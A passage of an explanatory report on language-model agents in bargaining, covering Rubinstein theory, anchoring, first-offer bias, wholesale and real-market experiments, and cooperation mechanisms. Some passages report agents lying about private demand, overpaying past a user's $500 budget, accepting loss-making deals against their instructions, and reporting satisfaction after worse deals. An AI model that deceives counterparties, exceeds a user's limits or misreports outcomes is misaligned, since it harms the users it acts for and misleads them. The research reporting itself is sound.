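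Let d₁ be the discount factor of the player that proposes first and d₂ that of the other player. Let x be the share the first player keeps when it makes an offer, and y the share the second player keeps when it makes one. If the second player refuses, it can get y a round later, which is worth d₂y to it now. The first player offers exactly that much, so 1 − x = d₂y. The same reasoning applies when the second player proposes, so 1 − y = d₁x. Together, the two equations give

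x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

The second player accepts at once, since it can't do better by waiting. The table shows the result applied to the 9-point surplus in the Escape Room.

| Discount factors (first proposer, other player) | First proposer's share of the surplus | Payment if the door-taker proposes first | Payment if the lever-puller proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
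| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.53 | 5.26 | 5.74 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.71 | 3.57 | 7.43 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 0.36 | 6.79 | 4.21 |

The first proposer's advantage comes from what the other player would lose by refusing. If a payoff becomes worthless after one round, d₂ is 0 and the first proposer keeps everything, as in the ultimatum game. If both players lose only a tenth by waiting a round, the other player loses little by refusing, and the split is close to equal. The split gets closer to equal as both discount factors approach 1.

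Being more patient than the opponent can matter more than going first. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 that faces one with 0.8 gets 71% of the surplus if it proposes first and still 64% if it proposes second. Real bargaining partly fits this pattern. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid lower prices. But a language model loses nothing by waiting unless the scoring rule penalizes delay or its user is worse off for waiting.

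A known deadline can reverse the first mover's advantage. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and there are only two rounds. The second player makes the last offer and can keep nearly everything, which is worth 0.9 in the first round, so the first player has to offer 0.9 and keeps only 0.1. With three rounds, the first player makes both the opening and final offers and gets 0.91. When there are few rounds and both players are patient, making the final offer is worth much more than making the opening one.

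A recent competition tested this theory against a mix of people, language-model agents and simpler programs. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) describe their entry, an agent that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. In the bargaining games, two players alternate offers to divide a sum that loses value each round. An early version of the agent followed the theory and opened by asking for less than half whenever its opponent would have the final offer. The researchers call this their largest design error, since most players were happy to settle near an even split.

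In games where the players knew neither each other's discount factors nor the number of rounds, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers that gave them exactly half and 61% of those that gave them 48%. More patient opponents held out for larger shares, but the difference was much smaller than Rubinstein's formula implies. Against an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives a responder the whole sum if it loses nothing by waiting and 17% if its discount factor is 0.8. Srivastava and Aglan estimate that typical AI opponents in these two positions accepted shares of about 51% and 28%. Opponents held out for 3 or 4 percentage points more when the researchers' agent had proposed first, so making the opening offer did not make them easier to bargain with.

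The researchers replayed recorded games with different strategies. Demanding only what the theory recommended did much worse than the final version, which adjusted its demands to what other players usually got. Always insisting on half also did badly. The size of these losses is uncertain because some replays required guessing how an opponent would have reacted, but both strategies also did badly in replays that required no guessing. Arnold (2026) describes a related problem from the same competition in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*. When a discount factor is very close to 1, the formula can set an agent's demand at everything or nothing, so Arnold limited demands to between 30% and 70%.

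The first player had an advantage in *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), in which models played an ultimatum game that could last several rounds. In English, the first player averaged 61 points and the second 37. But the first player's average may be inflated. The two averages add up to 98, although only 92% of games ended in an accepted offer, so if the players were dividing 100 points, some games without an agreement must still have awarded points. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the order of proposals had only a small effect.

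### The pull of the first number

An agent can anchor a negotiation without any special right to propose. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told sellers to open above their target price in negotiations over 161 products from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The table shows how far this instruction moved the average price towards the seller, as a percentage of the gap between the two sides' target prices. The percentages are calculated from the buyers' scores in the paper.

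| Model on both sides | Buyer not warned | Buyer warned about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44% | 31% |

In one negotiation over an apartment, a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When instructed to open high, it started at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price was $300 higher, but if both sides simply met halfway between their opening prices, raising one opening by $200 would add only $100. The instruction may also have made the seller tougher throughout the negotiation, so anchoring may not explain the whole increase.

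Buyers often did not realize they had done badly. In 32 of 50 negotiations the researchers examined closely, GPT-4o buyers reported higher satisfaction after paying the higher price, apparently because they had talked the seller down from a high opening price. An agent's report that it got a good deal therefore gives its user only weak evidence that it did.

Reasoning helped in some cases. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 18% of the gap when faced with a high opening offer, and almost nothing when it was warned about the tactic. Without a warning, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did no better than GPT-4o, but when warned it lost 14% of the gap, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect could be quite different in newer ones.

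*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the opening price from that of the seller's general toughness. The researchers changed only a camera's opening price, and then let the buyer name a price first.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
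| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the opening price by $30 lowered the final price by $5 to $15, no more than one would expect from agents that meet halfway. Two of the three buyers paid less when they went first, but Gemini 1.5 Flash, which lost the least from a high opening price, paid more. Going first lets an agent set a good anchor, but a weak negotiator may name a poor one.

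Such wasted openings also appear in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), where any price between $225,000 and $235,000 benefited both sides. In a version that allowed only numbers, the more assertive model sellers opened at $227,500 to $228,000. Unless such a seller later raises its price, it can get at most 30% of the surplus. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed early on the lowest price they would accept. People usually settled around the midpoint of $230,000.

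The first number can also influence other agents that are under no pressure to match it. In the simulated market of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), buyers and sellers posted public offers. The side that moved first opened with widely varying prices, while the other side's opening prices clustered around the first offer. Following the first offer can be sensible, because an agent that knows only its own costs or values can learn from another trader's price, but a trader that understands this can post a misleading price.

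Moving first does not always matter much. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which covers 13 models including Claude Opus 4.7, found that the models' characteristic differences in surplus persisted whether the buyer or the seller opened.

### Taking the first adequate offer

When several sellers compete for one buyer, being first can decide who gets the deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), by Microsoft researchers and colleagues, studies this in a simulated market. Assistant agents shop for customers who want particular dishes or building services, along with extras such as parking. They search for businesses, ask the businesses' agents questions, receive offers and pay for one. Each assistant has instructions to find the lowest-priced business that meets all the requirements.

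The assistants chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and they rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least. When it hired contractors, it chose the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The paper describes the advantage of replying first as 10- to 30-fold, which overstates the GPT-4.1 result.

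Being first in a list mattered much less. When a search returned three identical businesses, the strongest models tested (GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose each about equally often, while Qwen3-4B, a small model, favoured the third. But the strongest models usually stopped searching once they received an offer.

Suppose three businesses each quote a price at random between $8 and $12 for the same meal. A customer whose agent takes the first quote pays $10 on average, whereas one whose agent waits for all three and takes the lowest pays $9. If agents took the first quote, businesses would also have little reason to offer low prices, because a fast business wouldn't need to and a slow one couldn't win customers whose agents had already paid someone else.

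Customers lose nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so the selection rates do not show how much customers lost. Another experiment gives indirect evidence of a loss. When Bansal and colleagues gave the assistants 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses made a poor early offer more likely. The longer list may also have confused the models, and GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning.

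The habit seems to persist in some newer shopping agents. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that operate websites directly and reviewed 200 shopping sessions. In unsuccessful sessions, the agent often stopped after comparing only a few visible products that met the basic requirements, which the paper calls "premature search closure". A shop can exploit this by placing profitable products first. O'Neill and colleagues' agents were similarly ready to settle, accepting most deals without a counteroffer.

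### Comparing offers before choosing

A buyer's agent can avoid rewarding speed by collecting offers until a fixed time before comparing them. Waiting is a disadvantage if good offers expire or the customer is in a hurry, but neither reason explains why an agent would stop after one offer when others are seconds away.

Training can teach a seller to test all the buyers before choosing one to pursue. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained seller immediately concentrated on the highest bidder, whose budget was $25.40, and never discovered that another buyer had a budget of $40.11. After training through trial and error, the seller asked all three for the list price of $34.99 before choosing whom to pursue. One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00, while the others barely changed theirs.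 These are individual transcripts, so they illustrate the change in strategy but are weak evidence of how much it helps.

Simultaneous bidding removes the advantage of replying first by changing the rules rather than the agents. In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Agents can't see each other's bids, so they have no first number to copy. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies auctions in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. Bidders have reason to bid less than the job is worth to them, so the agent that values it most can lose by bidding too low. In the paper's simulations, the resulting efficiency losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case.

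Removing the advantage of moving first does not make the division equal. Suppose either of two agents in the Escape Room could pull the lever, and each secretly named the payment it would accept, so that neither moved first. As in the glove game, they would undercut each other until the payment was barely above 1, leaving the door-taker with nearly all of the 9 points. The result would be the same if the door-taker had made a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

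## What else makes one agent end up with more than another?

Even when it makes no difference who goes first, agents can differ in skill, patience, knowledge and instructions, and one may have an easier role. Some of these differences give an agent bargaining power: one that loses little by waiting can hold out for better terms, and its opponent may be right to accept them. Other unequal results come from mistakes, as when an agent pays more for something than it is worth to its user. We can test for mistakes by putting a better agent in the same position. If it gets more from the same opponent, the first agent's mistakes explain at least part of its low share.

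### A wholesale deal with a hidden fact

Liang and Xu designed the experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* to separate several of these causes. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the standard version, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them to the public for $60. They negotiate how many units the buyer will take and the total price. Public demand averages either 80 units or 40, with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer knows which average applies, but the seller knows only that both are equally likely.

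The buyer has to order before it knows exactly how much it will sell, and unsold units are worthless. The best order equals average demand, because one more unit would then have an even chance of selling and would bring in $30 on average, exactly what it costs to make. If demand is normally distributed, the best order creates a surplus of about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low.

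The agents take turns making offers, with optional messages, for up to ten rounds. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each has a discount factor, and both factors appear in each agent's prompt. For a buyer with a factor of 0.4, a deal in the third round is worth only 0.4² = 16% of what the same deal would have been worth in the first.

As a benchmark, Liang and Xu computed an equilibrium in which each side makes its best offer given its beliefs and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. If the buyer opens, its order reveals its demand and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Negotiations in this equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average.

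The table shows the results of the main experiment, 2,160 negotiations in which each model played against itself. Surplus is a percentage of the highest possible amount, and a loss-making deal is one that leaves either side with a negative expected profit.

| | Agreements | Rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
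| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

The agents nearly always agreed, but they lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors. This was partly because sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80. An order of 60 suits neither kind of buyer and would waste about $366 of surplus with either.

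Stronger models chose better quantities but took longer to agree, so their advantage disappeared after discounting for delay. Qwen3-Max took the longest, 3.75 rounds, and kept only 50.8% of the possible surplus, less than any baseline model. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since models can exchange offers in seconds and the penalty for delay here comes from the scoring rule. However, the agents lost points for delay even though they knew the rule.

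### Deals that should never have happened

The loss-making deals were errors. The other side's bargaining power can't force an agent to accept a loss, because the agent can always walk away with zero. The prompts also told both sides to refuse any deal with a negative profit.

Nearly all these deals came from the only two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the baseline model that does reason, made such deals 2.9% of the time. The two non-reasoning models are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress. In 109 of the 138 errors that Liang and Xu classified, a buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. In the other 29, a seller accepted less than its production cost. Sellers can check a deal more easily because they only need to multiply the quantity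 by $30, while buyers have to estimate sales under uncertain demand. A short program that calculates both sides' profits before a deal becomes final would catch either mistake.

Consumers also risk having an agent exceed their budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an example from research by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically sells for $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and then agreed to pay $900, $400 over budget. The agent could have refused, even if holding firm at $900 put the seller in a strong position.

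The same research found that weaker seller agents earned up to 14% less profit than sellers in negotiations between equally capable agents. This result is harder to classify because a seller that settles for less may have made no obvious mistake, even though a better negotiator would have earned more.

### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of model capability in trades of real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

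Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned at the end that only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

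In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These are large differences when the median price is $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did.

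Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for identical items, so much of it may come from differences in what the agents traded. Even the estimates for identical items may include some advantage from finding better trading partners. Still, the design comes close to the test of putting a better agent in the same position, because each person had the same goods and price limits, and so the same initial bargaining power, whichever model they got.

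### Did people notice that their agent was weaker?

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

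Participants also ranked the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time (p = 0.345), but with so few people, the survey could easily have missed a real preference. The fairness scale has another weakness, because deals unfair in opposite directions average out to the middle.

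The stakes were also small. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average participant took part in about five, so a disadvantage of roughly $2.50 on each would add up to about $13. People may not have cared, or they may have cared more about which things they got than about the price. They might be more alert when an agent negotiates their rent or salary, though an individual user would normally have no parallel market to compare with. The results fit those of Takenami and colleagues, whose buyer agents reported higher satisfaction after paying more.

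### A strong model can be a weak seller

*Project Deal* compares two models from one company. Liang and Xu found the same advantage for the stronger model when they paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a GPT-5-mini seller gave away 52.3% of the surplus, while a GPT-5.2 seller gave away 37.9%. Against a GPT-5-mini buyer, the figures were 41.9% and 35.2%. GPT-5.2 also held out longer when it sold to GPT-5-mini than when the roles were reversed.

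Models from different companies did not follow such a simple order. In self-play, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With complete information, Rubinstein's formula would give the buyer an average of about 43% rather than 50%, because the seller was more patient in two of the four settings and the buyer in only one. OpenAI's 40% is therefore close to what the bargaining positions alone would predict, but they don't explain Qwen's 70%.

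Games between the three flagship models can show whether Qwen agents are good buyers or bad sellers, which self-play cannot. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing, including self-play. Liang and Xu report most of these figures, and the one for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from their averages.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
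| **GPT-5.2** | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the worst seller against every buyer and the best buyer against every seller. Its 91.4% in self-play comes from pairing the best buyer with the worst seller. GPT-5.2 was the weakest buyer of the three but a tough seller.

In Liang and Xu's games between models from different companies, Gemini 3 Pro did best overall with 57% of the surplus, followed by GPT-5.2 with 49% and Qwen with 44%. These figures give equal weight to each model's results as buyer and seller against each of the other two companies. Liang and Xu also describe Gemini as the strongest buyer, with an average of 66.7%, but that average is misleading because half of the sellers Gemini faced were Qwen, a weak seller that Qwen buyers never faced in these games. When both bought from GPT-5.2,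 Qwen got 59.1% and Gemini 54.3%.

The agents' written reasoning partly explains the difference. Gemini usually opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits and covering its costs. As a seller, Qwen tended to add a small margin to its production cost, which left the buyer nearly all of the surplus. Qwen's small share seems to reflect a poor strategy more than a weak position, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini kept much more with the same costs and information.

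When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the companies kept their order, so persuasive language alone does not explain the pattern. GPT-5-mini buyers' share did rise, however, from 41.9% to 51.3%. The results also do not show that a company's training causes a particular bargaining style, because there are only three models per company and Qwen's self-play figures range from 52.7% for the baseline model to 91.4% for the flagship. An update could easily change the order.

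*Project Deal* and this experiment are therefore compatible. Paying for a stronger agent seems to help within a family of models, but a user choosing between families also needs to know how each model performs in the role it will have. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that negotiating ability did not improve at all with better models, but it covers only four models. The much larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents took more from weaker ones, so the broad claim that capability makes no difference is hard to defend.

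### Patience as a number in the prompt

Liang and Xu describe patience as the strongest single influence on how agents divided the surplus, responsible for "90% of explained variance". But the four factors they varied in their main experiment (the buyer's demand, who proposed first, the two discount factors and the models' tier) together explain only 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share.

| Factor | Variation in the buyer's share that it explains |
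|---|---|
| Discount factors | 13.8% |
| Model tier | 1.3% |
| Buyer's demand | 0.3% |
| Who proposed first | 0.0% |
| All four | 15.4% |

Patience accounts for 13.8 of those 15.4 percentage points, or 90%. The researchers divided the explained variation with the Shapley value, treating the four factors as players. The other 84.6% of the variation comes from chance and from anything the calculation leaves out, including which company made the model. That omission matters because the buyer's average share in self-play differed more between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max (37.9% and 91.4%) than between the two most extreme patience settings (40.2% and 70.9%).

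The 90% figure also depends on the discount factors the researchers chose. They gave some agents 0.4 and others 0.9, which is a huge difference. If every agent had been given 0.9, patience would have explained nothing. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much patience would matter in a real market.

Buyers got almost the same share of the surplus whether they proposed first (54.1%) or second (52.8%).

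The more patient agent got a larger share, as theory predicts, but the splits were more even than in equilibrium. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer got 40.2%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the positions were reversed, the buyer got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. In both cases, the more patient side did not fully use its bargaining power.

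A user can also tell an agent to be more or less patient than the user really is. Liang and Xu compared three prompted discount factors, always with a very patient opponent. For sellers whose true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average when prompted with 0.9, which fits Rubinstein's theory. But for buyers whose true factor was 0.9, five models earned more when prompted with a lower one, perhaps because they settled sooner.

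Such exaggeration would be harder in practice than in the experiment, where the prompt presented the false number to both agents as fact. A real opponent has no reason to believe a claim of patience and can make the same claim. The estimated gains are also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of the three values after seeing the results.

### Keeping information private

The buyer in the wholesale game knows more about demand than the seller, and it can sometimes profit by lying about it. Suppose the seller believes whatever the buyer claims about demand and always gives it the same share of the surplus. If that share is half, a high-demand buyer does worse by lying. It earns about $1,080 if it is honest, but if it pretends that demand is low, it gets 40 units for $1,680, resells them for $2,400 and earns only $720.

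If the buyer's share is 13% of the surplus, it earns $281 by being honest and $364 by pretending. In this simplified version, the buyer earns more by lying whenever it would otherwise get less than about 20% of the surplus. Lying also reduces the total surplus from $2,161 to $1,200, because the buyer orders half as much as it should.

Liang and Xu looked for this behaviour in the agents' reasoning. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones at a rate of 1.3%. The agents seem to have understood which kind of buyer has a reason to lie. But buyers lied least often when they were impatient, which is when lying would have helped them most.

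Giving everyone full information removes this kind of lie but can cause other problems. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan and colleagues tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in self-play. In one game, two agents trade goods that they value differently. Each agent knows its own values, and the researchers also told it either which goods the other agent preferred or exactly how much the goods were worth to that agent.

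Knowing another agent's exact values can help an agent gain more while lowering the total, as an invented example shows. Agent A has two apples, each worth 1 point to A and 3 to B. Agent B has two pears, each worth 3 points to A and 1 to B. If they swap two apples for two pears, each gains 4 points. If A gives only one apple for both pears, A gains 5 and B gains 1. The total gain falls from 8 to 6, but B is still better off than without a deal. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B should accept this offer. If A knows only which fruit B prefers, it can't be sure.

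One pair of Claude Sonnet 5 agents did much the same. They made the even swap when they knew only each other's preferences, but when they knew the exact values, they made a one-for-two trade that created 75% of the possible gain. Across 90 such markets, however, exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72.1% of the maximum to 85.6%, while reducing GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. Exact values also help agents find good trades, but GPT-6 Sol had little room to improve because it was already close to the maximum without them.

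The researchers scored how evenly agents divided a fixed surplus as 4 × (buyer's share) × (seller's share). An even split scores 1, an 80–20 split 0.64, a 95–5 split 0.19 and a failed negotiation 0. The table shows average scores for negotiations of up to six messages.

| Model | Agents know only that a deal is possible | Agents know both sides' exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
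| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Both agents got the same information here, so a likely reason for the lopsided results is the order of moves. The sixth message could only accept or reject, so the agent that opened also made the last offer, in the fifth message. Given the other side's exact limit, it could ask for nearly the whole surplus. GPT-6 Sol had the same opportunity but divided the surplus more evenly with exact information than without.

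Full information reduced the gains from trade most in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price and could not revise it. If a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40, any price in between benefits both. But if each knows the other's figure and tries to get most of the gain, the buyer may offer $50 and the seller ask for $70, and they don't trade. When Erdogan and colleagues revealed only how the traders' values and costs ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 agents 97.4%. With the exact figures, they achieved 64.1% and 62.1%.

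### Rules that reward honesty

Some rules remove the reason to lie about values. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is always at least as good as any other bid. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $8. An honest bidder wins, pays $8 and gains $2. Bidding $9 would change nothing, and bidding $7 would lose the item. Bidding $12 would make a difference only if the highest rival bid were between $10 and $12, and then the bidder would pay more than the item is worth to it.

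In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction of this type 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close. The item still went to the right bidder every time with both models. The experiment shows that a model may fail to follow an optimal strategy even when that strategy is simply to bid its true value, but two models with 30 trials each are too few to show how common this is.

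The researchers also had three agents try to divide a set of goods, but only 4.2% of those trials succeeded. A single-item auction is a much easier test than a negotiation, where agents can mislead each other in many ways and no simple payment rule makes honesty the best strategy.

### The person behind the agent

Two users with the same model and position can get different results if they instruct their agents differently. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had different people write prompts for the same model. According to Liang and Xu, the agents' results reproduced and even amplified the differences between those people. A user who is bad at explaining what they want, or who writes a timid prompt, may therefore lose more by delegating than by negotiating in person.

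*Project Deal* found that instructions had much less effect. Some employees told their agents to haggle hard, while others told theirs to be nice to colleagues. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and after allowing for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant advantage. Buyers with aggressive agents did not pay less either. This is weaker evidence than the random assignment of models, because people chose their own instructions and those who wanted aggressive agents may have differed in other ways.

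The two results conflict less than they appear to, because how much a factor seems to matter depends on how far the researchers vary it, as with patience. In the MIT competition, where prompts mattered a great deal, Vaccaro and colleagues ran every agent on the same small model, so the agents differed in little besides their prompts. *Project Deal* compared Anthropic's strongest model with its smallest, while the differences in instructions came from interviews of less than ten minutes.

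Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books, and Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

The agents traded well, but they often didn't know enough about what their users wanted, so a skilled agent could still bargain for the wrong book. When participants and their agents separately ranked the same ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

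In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Prices don't reveal this kind of error, since a tougher negotiator might have paid less for the same duplicate.

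## Which rules of the game make cooperation the selfish choice?

Negotiating skill can win an agent's user a larger share, but it doesn't by itself give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperation mechanism is a rule added to a game that can make cooperation the better choice for selfish players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.) compares four of them: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four let players act as they could before, and none adds points from outside the game.

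The calculations below use the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.

### Playing again with the same partner

Suppose that after every round, another one follows with probability *p*. Both players cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on both defect permanently. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A player that keeps cooperating expects a total of

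2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2 / (1 − *p*).

A player that defects now gets 3 points in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when 2 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 3 + *p* / (1 − *p*), which means *p*, the chance of another round, must be at least 1/2. At *p* = 0.8, the setting in *CoopEval*, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7.

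The punishment is credible because defecting is the best reply to a partner that defects. But it is harsh, since a single mistake ends cooperation forever. A shorter punishment can also work if the probability *p* of another round is high enough. Defecting gains an agent 1 point, and each round of punishment that is played loses it 1 point. The expected loss from one round of punishment is therefore only *p*, which is always less than the gain. With two rounds, the expected loss is *p* + *p*², which is enough to deter defection when *p* is at least about 0.62.

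### A record that follows each player

When partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so other players have to punish the defector. Under a norm called standing, every player starts "good" and becomes "bad" by defecting against a good partner. Good players cooperate with each other and defect against bad ones. A good player that defects against another good player gets 3 points once and then 1 per round instead of 2, so the chance of another round must again be at least 1/2.

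This norm requires a lot of information. Suppose A cheats B. C then meets A and defects, as the norm requires. If D meets C next and sees only that C defected in its last match, D may mistake C for a cheat and punish it for enforcing the norm. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of record. The short record lists the partner's recent matches, and the long record also shows what the opponents in those matches had done before.

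### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that chooses an action for any player that delegates to it. It announces its plan in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. The game then has three options:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
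| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 points by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating without the mediator. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to delegate, and both get the cooperative payoff.

Delegating also never gives a player fewer points than defecting, whatever the other player does, so it weakly dominates defection. But a player that expects its partner to defect gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection can still be an equilibrium.

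If the mediator also cooperated for a player that delegated alone, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and the players would face the original dilemma again.

### A contract that charges defectors

Under a contract, the players agree on side payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose a lone defector has to pay *t* points to the cooperator:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
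|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **Defect** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If a lone defector must pay the cooperator *t* points, cooperating is the better response to a cooperator when 2 > 3 − *t* and to a defector when *t* > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *t* is more than 1, so cooperation is then the dominant strategy. With a payment of 2, for example, a lone defector ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. If both players cooperate, neither pays anything.

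The contract takes effect only if both players sign. A player that expects its partner to sign gets 2 points by signing and 1 by refusing, so signing is the selfish choice too. Joint consent is important because cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not follow if each player can only commit to side payments on its own, as Jackson and Wilkie proved in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005).

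### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues combine these arguments in one theorem. It applies to any game in which players choose once and simultaneously, and to any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of that game. With mediation or contracts, selfish players can reach the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition, or with reputation that uses the full long record, if another round is likely enough. In the proof, players follow the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from it.

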